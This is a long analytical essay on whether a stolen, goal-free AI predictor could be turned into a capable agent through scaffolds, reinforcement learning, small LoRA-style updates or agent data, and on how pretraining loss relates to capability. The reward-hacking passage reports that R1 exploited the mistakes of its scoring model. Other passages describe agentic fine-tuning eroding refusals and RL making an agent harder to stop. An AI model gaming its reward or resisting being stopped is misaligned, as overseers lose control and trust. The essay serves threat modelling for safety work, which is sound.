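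Scaffolds had more effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with Pi and 2.6 million with mini-swe-agent. AISI found a larger reduction in an earlier test on hacking tasks. After two weeks of work on the scaffold, success rose by nearly 10 percentage points, and the agent needed about 13% as many tokens to reach a success rate of 25%. By 2026, AISI was using a simple scaffold and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and the newest models still succeeded almost every time on its longest narrow hacking tasks, the longest of which would take a human expert about 12 hours.

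A scaffold can even lower a model's score. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) reports tests in which models had to write a missing piece of a large program. A 32-billion-parameter model trained for agent work scored 67% when it answered directly, but only 40% in a scaffold that made it find the relevant files itself in ten steps. With 75 steps, it scored 64%. The same ten-step scaffold raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter version from 6% to 25%.

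StateM, cited in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), may be an exception to the trend towards simple scaffolds. It reached 95.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, through what its developers call harness scaling ("harness" is another word for scaffold). But the score alone does not show how much the scaffold contributed, because the same model might do nearly as well in a simple loop.

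### Where the skill lies

Simple scaffolds have caught up, most likely because developers now train models to do what scaffolds used to do for them. A scaffold from 2024 might divide a coding task into finding the fault, writing a repair and testing it. A newer model does this without being told. The survey of agent design reports that mini-swe-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines of code, reached 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5, against 77.6% for a much richer scaffold.

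This makes the results for 2026 models a poor guide to how a stolen Predictor would do in a simple loop. The Predictor would lack those models' training in using tools and recovering from errors. An elaborate scaffold might help it, as it helped the models of 2024, but the Predictor would probably start from a lower level because developers had at least trained the 2024 models to follow instructions.

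Using the Predictor as an adviser avoids this problem, because the agent already has the skill. Anyone can download Kimi K3, which solved 97.5% of the coding tasks using only a command line. A thief does not need the Predictor to get a capable coding agent, and the Predictor could hardly improve one on tasks like these. It might help much more on tasks where feedback is slow, such as judging how a government would respond to a threat. The experiments with games, household tasks and websites provide little evidence about such tasks.

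## Experiments that fine-tune predictors into agents

Developers fine-tune recent models, mostly with reinforcement learning, to give them practice in using tools and recovering from errors. A scaffold cannot give a predictor that practice. LawZero's safety theorem does not cover this kind of training, so the best guide to how it would change a stolen Predictor is how it has changed other models.

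### How reinforcement learning changes a predictor

In reinforcement learning (RL), a language model attempts a task several times, sampling each word from its next-word probabilities. A program scores the attempts and changes the model's weights to make the better ones more likely. The trained model still outputs probabilities for words, but they now depend on both what people tend to write and what earned a high score.

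A common method, called GRPO, compares attempts at the same task. If an attempt scores r, its advantage is

A = (r − mean score) / (standard deviation of the scores)

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of 16 attempts at a maths problem are correct. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 attempts fail, their scores are equal, so each has an advantage of 0 and training reinforces none of them.

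RL of this kind therefore needs occasional successes to start from. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. If it solves the problem 0.01% of the time, the chance is 0.16%.

The best-known case of RL directly on a base model is R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The researchers started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages and e-books, and gave it no worked examples. A program rewarded the model for maths answers that matched the known results, code that passed tests, and putting its reasoning and answer in the right format. At each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions.

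R1-Zero solved 15.6% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American school students, at the start of training and 77.9% after 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. Its answers became much longer during training, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches, although nobody had shown it how. It also mixed English and Chinese in the same answer.

The base model's training text included a lot of maths and code, and some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's researchers think this exposure let the base model produce plausible solutions, from which RL could pick out the good ones. LawZero's Predictor would presumably also learn from worked solutions, though it would treat them as records of what somebody wrote.

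R1-Zero learned to reason more than to act. Even R1, which had further training, could not use a search engine or a calculator. DeepSeek had done little RL on software engineering because each attempt took so long to evaluate. It used a second model to score answers on tasks that a simple program cannot check, such as writing. R1 learned to exploit that model's mistakes when trained against it for too long, so DeepSeek used these scores only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. A thief would have the same problem when training a stolen predictor to pursue a goal that is hard to check.

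The Predictor would also need a way to make attempts. A thief could have it write word by word, as a scaffold would, or first fine-tune it to continue text. Nobody has tried either with a contextualized model.

### Whether the training adds ability

Researchers disagree about whether RL gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. If it mainly does the second, a stolen Predictor would already have most of the abilities a thief wants, but an agent trained from it would share its limits.

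Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. Suppose a model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 1% of the time, and RL changes these rates to 80% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 5.5% to 40%, but average pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%.

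Yue and colleagues found this pattern in maths, programming and problems that include pictures. They compared models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, before and after RL. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the originals overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of maths problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during RL, while the share solved within 256 attempts kept falling.

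Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result, because the pattern was the same for code as for maths, and a program that passes every test is very unlikely to be a guess. The researchers also read the reasoning behind the original model's correct answers to the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. It had solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. They also found that the original model gave high probability to the trained model's answers. They concluded that RL had taught the models no new ways to reason. Training a model on a stronger model's written reasoning did widen the range of problems it could solve.

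Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, went further and tried to match RL without any training. If p is the probability that a model gives to a whole answer, their method draws answers in proportion to p⁴, which strongly favours those the model already finds likely. The program writes part of an answer, rewrites it from a random point, and decides which version to keep mainly by comparing their probabilities. It never learns whether an answer is correct. The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B were:

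| Method | Maths (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Favouring likely words one at a time | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Favouring likely whole answers | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| RL on maths problems | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

The method generated about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. A later version, *Power-SMC* (2026), is 7 to 40 times faster at similar accuracy. A thief could use such a method without changing the weights, but it would not give the model a goal, because it favours likely text whether or not that text helps the thief.

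It also seems to fail on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (*What RL Brings to Reasoning*, 2026) tested it on Qwen3-4B-Base, a true base model. On MATH-500, it raised accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, while RL reached 84.4%. On AIME problems from four years of the competition, it did no better than always choosing the most likely next word, while RL nearly doubled accuracy, from 10.0% to 19.3%.

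In the same experiments, the researchers ran the base model and the RL model side by side. They used the RL model's next word only where the two models' first choices differed, at about 4% of positions, and this recovered 90.5% of the gain from RL. Making the base model start its answer with "Alright", as the RL model did, recovered 35% of the gain. The base model could therefore carry out most of the reasoning, but it could not choose the right word at the important points by itself, even with the improved sampling.

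Other researchers blame the falling pass@k on the training recipe. ProRL, an NVIDIA project from 2025, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual, on logic puzzles and science as well as maths and code. The trained model solved some problems that the original had failed on every attempt. But the original had already learned from R1's written reasoning, so it was not a base model. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that ProRL's progress stopped after about 3,000 steps and resumed when training used 512 attempts per problem instead of 16. For a problem that the model solves once in 10,000 attempts, this change raises the chance of at least one success from 0.16% to 5%.

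Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, explain why pass@256 can fall even while a model is learning something new. If one of eight attempts at a problem succeeds, the model would almost certainly solve it within 256 attempts, so more training on that problem can hardly improve pass@256. But it can make the model's answers less varied, so that the model stops solving some other problems. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, pass@1 on two hard tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The model still became able to solve some problems during training that it had previously failed 256 times. When the researchers trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult tests.

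A thief could also use a stronger model to help train the stolen one. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes training in which a teacher model guides the student on problems at or beyond its limit, and RL then reinforces what the student has learned. This improved both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models.

The evidence that RL brings out ability a model already has is strongest for short problems and small amounts of training. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 stages of RL on GSM8K, during which its accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. The original model could already solve 94.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, and training did not make correct and mistaken reasoning easier to tell apart from the model's internal activity. The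 gain was small and the problems were easy, so there was little for RL to add.

The distinction matters less for long tasks. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that making each step more reliable can make a long task feasible, because errors compound. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes a 100-step task about once in 5 billion attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds about once in 170. RL that produced this improvement would in practice give the model a new ability, even though it taught no new kind of step.

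### Training on tasks with many steps

Yue and colleagues left open whether RL would do more for agents that act repeatedly and observe the results. By 2026, researchers had begun to test this.

In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions with a search tool. They trained one version with RL on 200 questions and another to imitate expert solutions to the same questions. They then gave each version 64 attempts at every test problem, with up to five rounds of search. The table shows how many of the 100 problems of each type were solved at least once.

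| Type of problem | Original | Imitation | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, without search | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two separate searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| A second search that depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expanded what the agent could do on the last type of problem, where it gained five problems and lost one. This is weak evidence, because differences of a few problems can arise by chance. On the maths problems, which it was not trained on, the RL version gained three and lost three. The contrast with imitation is clearer. On the last type, nine problems were solvable only by the RL version and one only by the imitator. Training on a few hundred expert examples may therefore work much less well than practice.

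In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared models trained with multi-turn reinforcement learning (RL) to the originals on programming, tool use, database queries and crossing a frozen lake. The RL models solved more tasks no matter how many attempts both had. But when the researchers put an original Qwen3-4B and its RL version in the same situation, the RL version chose the better next step only 47% of the time in programming and 43% on the lake. In programming, the average quality of steps fell during training while the success rate on whole tasks rose.

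The RL version handled mistakes better. The researchers inserted a wrong action and let both versions continue. The RL version made the better next choice in about two thirds of cases. It completed 38.5% of the programming tasks, against 22.9% for the original. On the lake, the figures were 51.3% and 38.6%. Its advantage shrank or disappeared when the agent had only a few turns.

These results suggest that a thief could use a planner with good forecasts to choose good individual steps, and RL to make the agent more persistent after setbacks. That persistence would also make the agent harder for other people to stop. But both models had already been trained as assistants, so neither experiment started from a pure predictor, and some of what RL strengthened may have come from that earlier training.

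### How small the change can be

Turning a predictor into an agent may require only a tiny change to its weights. If each attempt ends in a win or a loss, the result provides at most one bit of information, so 100,000 attempts provide at most 12.5 kilobytes. Results provide less when success is rare or nearly certain, averaging about 0.08 bits each at a 1% success rate. R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts provided at most 5.3 million bits about correctness, or one bit for every 126,000 of the model's parameters.

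John Schulman of Thinking Machines Lab used this argument in a 2025 study, "LoRA Without Regret". LoRA is a way to fine-tune a model without changing its original weights. Each layer of a neural network contains a large grid of numbers, W, and LoRA replaces it with

W′ = W + AB

where A and B are much smaller grids and only they change in training. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers, but the smallest possible A and B contain only 8,192 between them.

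The post *sft v rl* (2025) quotes Schulman's estimate that 32 attempts at each of 10,000 maths problems provide at most 320,000 bits of information. The smallest LoRA for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 3 million trainable parameters, so it should have ample capacity to learn from these results. In the experiments, LoRA did match full fine-tuning on maths. According to Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to the study, LoRA needs about 67% of the computation that full fine-tuning does.

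Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced the change much further. Their method prepares fixed random adjustments to each layer, and training decides only how strongly to apply them. Layers can share the same few settings. The smallest update in their main comparison was 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after RL on harder maths problems were:

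| Numbers trained | School maths (GSM8K) | Average of six maths tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 53.2% |
| 100,352 | 92.8% | 54.6% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 55.2% |

Training 13 parameters gave about two thirds of the average improvement from training the whole model, and training 196 gave 87%. The paper highlights a rise from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, but its table lists a higher starting score, which makes the gain look much smaller. The improvement on the harder tests is more convincing.

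Imitation needed much larger updates than RL. In the GSM8K experiment, with only 13 adjustable numbers, the model reached 83% by learning from worked solutions and 91% with RL. Morris and colleagues suggest that an imitator has to store many details of the examples that do not matter for success, while the reward in RL reflects only what matters. Larger models needed smaller updates, which would help someone who had stolen a very large model.

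All these tests were in maths, and most of the models had already been trained as assistants. Qwen2.5-7B-Math apparently had not, and it needed a larger update. Updating 196 numbers gave it only 29% of the improvement from full training, while updating 392 gave 70%. Llama models also responded less than Qwen models, which may have been trained on similar problems. Nobody has shown that updating a few hundred numbers can turn a predictor into an agent that uses tools.

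The bit argument is also weak evidence about how hard it is to find the right change. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that RL should be many orders of magnitude less efficient than ordinary pretraining, because an RL attempt can take hundreds of thousands of tokens to produce one bit, while every pretraining token provides information. RL works much better than this comparison suggests, probably because a few bits can select a complicated behaviour if the weights already contain most of it, just as a short command can start a large program. If the weights lacked the behaviour, a few bits would not be enough to supply it.

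The one-bit limit applies only to the final result. An agent also receives error messages, web pages and other responses from the world. A thief could train the model to predict these responses too, and so get far more information from each attempt.

A small update is easy to share, so once someone had trained one that worked, anyone else with the same stolen weights could add it without repeating the training.

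### How much agent data a predictor needs

LIMI, a 2025 paper, shows that a few examples can improve an existing agent. Its researchers started with GLM-4.5, which the Chinese company Z.ai had already trained extensively for agent work, including by RL. They fine-tuned it on 78 carefully chosen records of complete tasks, and its score on AgencyBench, a test of long practical tasks, rose from 45.1% to 73.5%. Because they did not start with a predictor, the experiment does not show that so few examples could turn one into an agent.

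Researchers at Alibaba take the opposite view in *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025). They argue that an ordinary model has too much to learn during fine-tuning, because it must learn how agents behave and how to match expert examples at the same time. They therefore train the model to predict large amounts of agent data before fine-tuning it. The improvement in AliceAI's base model after training on tool use supports this view.

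Results from ordinary chat models also suggest that a model still has a lot to learn after training on a modest amount of agent data. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (Hahm, Min et al., 2025) trained three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on examples of web browsing. Their success rates on a set of realistic web tasks rose from 2–5% to 7–22%, so they were still far from competent agents, even though they already followed instructions before this training. These are small, old models, and a larger predictor would probably do better.

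The two positions are compatible if a model has to acquire most of the knowledge before RL. R1-Zero needed no worked examples in its RL because its base model had been trained on so many solutions. For an agent, the equivalent would be records of people and programs using tools, failing and trying again. If LawZero trains its Predictor on such records, as Bengio has suggested, it would do much of this preparation for a thief. Leaving them out would force the thief to supply them, but it would also make the Predictor worse at forecasting what agents do.

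### What a model loses when it learns to act

Hahm and colleagues were mainly interested in a side effect of agent training. Models trained only on harmless examples carried out harmful requests more often afterwards. The table shows each model before and after training on web browsing.

| Model | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2% → 22% | 24% → 62% | 32% → 8% |
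| GLM-4-9B-Chat | 5% → 17% | 27% → 54% | 3% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% → 7% | 14% → 57% | 3% → 13% |

Two of the models refused slightly more often after training but still completed many more harmful tasks, so the increase in completed tasks probably came more from greater skill than from less caution. In a similar experiment with code, all three models refused less and completed more harmful tasks. The same happened to two commercial models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

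LawZero's Predictor would have no trained refusals to lose, because a separate Guardrail refuses harmful requests. The finding matters more if a thief uses the Predictor to advise a downloaded chat model. That model may have been trained to refuse harmful requests, and training it as an agent could unintentionally weaken those refusals.

The Predictor could lose accuracy instead. Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Predicting vs. Acting* that models trained by RL to give answers people prefer were worse than their base models at predicting ordinary text. They argue that a model writes a long, coherent answer more easily if it settles on certain phrases in advance, and that these phrases then take up probability that a good predictor would give to other texts. RL also narrowed the output of Zhang and colleagues' maths models. In 16 answers to a problem, the base model used an average of 15.6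 different openings and the RL model used 3.2.

Li and colleagues think the conflict may be fundamental, because an agent benefits from committing to one course of action while a predictor has to allow for everything that might happen. Their experiments do not show how much RL would damage a Predictor's estimates of whether statements are true. A model could become worse at predicting how a stranger's letter continues and still estimate accurately whether a drug works. But a planner relies on accurate probabilities, so even moderate damage could matter.

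A thief can avoid the problem by keeping an untouched copy of the weights. LoRA makes a second full copy unnecessary, because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition that software can switch on or off. *Tina* (2025) lists this as an advantage of the method for reasoning models. Zhai and colleagues switched the addition off during training to compare the agent with the original model. A thief could switch it on to have the agent propose actions, then off to have the original Predictor estimate their effects.

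Zhang and colleagues' side-by-side experiment suggests that pairing a base model with an RL model can work better in some respects than using either alone. With 256 attempts per problem, the pair solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, against 61.4% for the RL model, because it kept much of the base model's variety. This method had to run both models for every word, but a thief's agent could run the original predictor much less often, perhaps only before important actions.

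The untouched copy would still have no data on the new agent, so it might underestimate the chances of plans that depend on the agent's later skill. A chess predictor trained only on ordinary players' games could make the same error about a sacrifice that a stronger player would make work. The thief could reduce this error by putting the agent's track record into the predictor's context. The agent would also have to use the forecasts well, which the models that Qian and colleagues tested often failed to do. RL could help with that too, by rewarding the agent for results it achieved using the forecasts.

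## Whether better predictors make better agents

Most of today's capable AI agents began as text predictors that developers then trained to act. If the quality of the predictor largely determines the quality of the agent, a very strong predictor would be valuable to a thief who wanted to build an agent, even if its designers had kept goals out of it. Testing whether predictor quality matters this much requires comparing many models, not just converting a single one. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures about their own models that make such comparisons easier.

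### Loss and perplexity

During pretraining, a language model reads a huge amount of text and learns to give a high probability to each next token. Researchers then test it on text that it has not seen. If the model gave probability pᵢ to the i-th token of a text with N tokens, then

loss = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model gave the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30, so the loss, which is their average, is 1.15 and the perplexity is 3.16. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among about three equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

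Loss also measures how well a model could compress text, because an efficient code uses fewer bits for more likely tokens. A token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so the four tokens above would take about 6.6 bits in total.

### Gwern and Barak on where the ability comes from

In 2011, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could remain a tool, like Google Maps. Karnofsky described a tool as software that calculates which action would best achieve some aim and shows the result to a person. An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action. Karnofsky thought this separation made tools much safer, but it also means someone could turn a tool into an agent by changing its last step.

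The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will turn predictors into agents because agents are better. One reason is speed. If half the time a process takes is spent on a person approving every decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only make the process twice as fast.

Gwern's other reason is that agents should be better at prediction, because they can choose what to observe and compute. Suppose a chemist wants to find the lowest temperature between 0 and 100 degrees at which a reaction works, to within a tenth of a degree. If she chooses each test after seeing the last result, she can halve the range every time and needs 10 tests, whereas she would need about 2,000 tests at random temperatures. Gwern adds that an agent can always imitate a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool if it has enough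 data to learn when acting does not help.

Some of Gwern's examples are actions only in a loose sense. One is attention, which lets a neural network give more weight to some parts of its input than to others. Modern language models learn attention through ordinary prediction training, without any reward for effects on the world, and LawZero's Predictor could use it too. The argument is stronger for choosing experiments, searching for information and deciding how long to work on a problem.

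The computer scientist Boaz Barak replied that agents have their uses and people will build them, but that most of the intelligence will come from large models trained to predict fixed data. He thinks this kind of training is hard to beat for a given amount of computing power. For GPT-3.5, he estimated that about 99.9% of the computation went into the predictor, and a small addition made it a useful chatbot.

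Gwern and Barak could both be right, since Gwern is comparing finished systems and Barak is asking which stage of training produces the ability. Both positions give reason to worry about a theft. If Barak is right, the thief gets the results of nearly all the expensive work with the weights. If Gwern is right, even a thief who only wanted better forecasts would have a reason to turn the predictor into an agent, because an agent could look for the missing evidence.

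### The planning overhang

Older discussions of AI risk usually imagined agents that started out weak and became more intelligent, so people would have had some experience with incompetent agents before they met competent ones. Language models instead gained broad knowledge and some skill at planning before they had much ability to pursue goals.

This order could create a planning overhang. The name comes from "hardware overhang", a stock of computing power that a new kind of program could exploit as soon as somebody invented it. In a planning overhang, the stock is models that forecast and plan well. They may be harmless by themselves, but the first agent that can query them would be much more effective than it would be alone. Work that makes the predictors more reliable adds to the stock, even if its purpose is safety.

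One proposed response is to develop agents sooner and planning tools more slowly, so that society encounters agents while they are still weak. LawZero instead wants the predictor to be as intelligent as possible before anyone gives it goals. If the overhang argument is right, every improvement to the Predictor increases the harm a theft could do.

The argument depends on how easily an agent can use the stored skill. In experiments by Qian and colleagues, most agents with access to a perfect simulator did no better than those without it. OpenAI's models provide another test, because their predictive ability hardly changed for about two years while their other abilities improved.

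### OpenAI's loss figures

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, takes a position close to Barak's. He writes that the many techniques of modern AI are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data. Two months earlier, in *An Alien Mind* (2026), he had similarly described the training of reasoning models as "unlocking" a capability of pretrained models.

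Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models on a fixed set of the company's own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

These differences are larger than they look. If the figures are natural logarithms per token, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 raises the typical probability of the correct token from 40% to 47%. The improvement multiplies with each token, so the better model would give a typical 100-token passage a probability about 3 million times higher.

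Cotra and Denain's analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), fits two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, seven months bring about as much improvement as the previous four years did. The ratio depends on how one fits the lines, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten.

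Some of the curve's shape could come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the test set is small and that between GPT-4 and GPT-4o OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens, which may affect the comparison. Mowshowitz still thinks the recent improvement is probably real.

The cause of the improvement is also in dispute. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the model it finished around March 2026 combined two years of ordinary research. If so, the improvement looks steep partly because two years of accumulated gains arrived at once, and it might not continue at that rate.

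### Equal losses and unequal abilities

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied to Pachocki with evidence that models with the same loss do not have similar abilities. This suggests that loss does not determine how good an agent can become. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

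Kaplan compared losses with scores on Anthropic's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were chat models, while OpenAI had trained o1 and o3 with large amounts of RL to reason at length before answering. The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, with almost no change in loss. It also rose from 130 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 140 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at nearly the same loss.

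The table also partly supports Pachocki. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, so between two chat models the better predictor was the more capable one. This is only one pair, and OpenAI may also have improved the later training of GPT-4.5. But o3 beat GPT-4.5 by 12 points despite being the worse predictor. A thief who took a predictor as good as GPT-4.5 and did little further training might end up with a less capable system than a company that started with a weaker predictor and trained it well.

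The same figures fit the idea of a planning overhang. OpenAI had a predictor nearly this good when it released GPT-4 in March 2023, but it did not release o1 until late 2024. The 22 points may come from ability the predictor already had before OpenAI learned how to use it, or from ability that RL created. Researchers still disagree about how much RL adds to a model. Someone who stole a predictor of that quality today would not have to wait for the method, because DeepSeek and others have published versions of it.

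### When loss fell and scores kept their pace

OpenAI's models provide another test, because their loss began to fall much faster after February 2026. If better prediction translates directly into ability, their capability scores should have started rising faster at about the same time.

Capability scores show no break in trend to match the break in loss, according to a METR research note from 5 December 2026 that Techkoll summarises. This is true of both METR's own capability index and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Before the break in loss, scores had climbed steadily while loss barely changed. On the ECI, o3 scored 147 in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155 that December, although Mowshowitz finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

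The METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long output. A model that answers a hard question badly when it responds immediately may answer it correctly after writing thousands of tokens of reasoning. Loss does not measure this skill, because it scores the model's predictions of text that someone else wrote. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI says that reasoning before answering does not lower a model's perplexity. The METR researchers hypothesize that OpenAI's progress came mainly from better use of long outputs in some periods and from better prediction in others, and that the capability indices reflect both.

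Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less dramatic than OpenAI's because Anthropic's loss had already been falling steadily, whereas OpenAI's had been almost flat. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, notes that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, because each company tested its models on its own data. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's newest internal model, from November 2026, has a much lower loss and a clearly higher capability score than its best released model. Prediction and ability improved together in that case, though Anthropic may have improved its RL at the same time.

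The timing of earlier jumps in capability points more towards RL. In late 2026, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* observed that OpenAI and Anthropic each doubled their rate of progress on the ECI once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. It suggests that both jumps may have come from large-scale RL for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. Epoch AI cautions that heavier use of RL, longer reasoning and more computing power per answer all arrived within a few months of each other, so their effects are hard to separate.

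Epoch AI also found that progress did not speed up on WeirdML V2, a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code for an unusual machine-learning task, without outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers had not aimed their RL at such conditions. If so, RL helps more when the training resembles the final task, and a thief with an unusual goal would benefit less from published methods.

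### Many models at once

Comparisons within one company involve only a few models. For a broader one, Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, collected 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. They ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the perplexity of the base model behind each one and fitted the equation

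ECI score = a + b × (log-perplexity of the base model) + c × (release date)

These two facts about a model accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. The value of c was 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), so a model scored about 7 points higher than one released a year earlier and built on an equally good predictor. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half of that progress did not require better prediction. Better predictors may account for the remaining 6.4 points, but this division is only approximate because the two trends cover different sets of models.

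The results hardly changed when Ivanov measured perplexity on web pages instead of code. At least among downloadable models, this makes it less likely that loss predicts capability only because recent models were trained on more code.

Ivanov concluded that a limit on perplexity could at most halve the rate of AI progress. The result also suggests that stolen weights could become more useful every year if methods for turning predictors into agents keep improving, even if the thief never improves the predictor. That inference goes somewhat beyond the data, because Ivanov compared different base models with equal perplexity, and the newer ones may have learned more about agents from their pretraining text.

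Older research shows why loss is a useful guide but can mislead. Du (2024) compared language models on 12 datasets and found that loss predicted their scores regardless of model size or the amount of training text. On some tasks, the models did no better than random guessing until their loss fell below a threshold.

A threshold of this kind would matter to a thief using RL, because RL needs occasional successes to start from. A modestly better predictor could make a previously hopeless training run affordable.

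Schaeffer and Koyejo (2024) studied why test scores are harder to forecast than loss. On a multiple-choice test, the result depends on the probabilities the model assigns to the wrong answers as well as the right one. If a model assigns the right answer a probability of 30%, it chooses correctly when three wrong answers share the rest equally, but not when one of them has 40%. Its loss on the right answer is the same in both cases. The same problem arises when a planner compares actions. Robotics experiments found that a model's average accuracy can be a poor guide to how well it controls a robot.

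### How much computation goes into RL

Barak's estimate that prediction takes 99.9% of the computation applied to the chatbots of 2022 and 2023. For Grok 4, released in July 2025, xAI said it had used about as much computing power on RL as on pretraining. To repeat that RL, a thief who had stolen only Grok 4's base model would have needed about as much computing power as pretraining took, along with the practice tasks and the programs that score them.

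Companies rarely publish how much of a model's training computation was RL. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. 机器之心 adds, citing a post by Anthropic's chief architect Sam McCandlish, that the figure was often far lower, even for some models that advanced the frontier. These totals don't show RL's share, but they suggest that research methods have become more important relative to computing power. A thief would get the results of better pretraining methods in the stolen weights, but would still have to find or reinvent the best RL methods.

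A thief who needed only one narrow skill might also succeed with much less RL than it would take to match the developer's own agent.

### Why correlation across models is weak evidence

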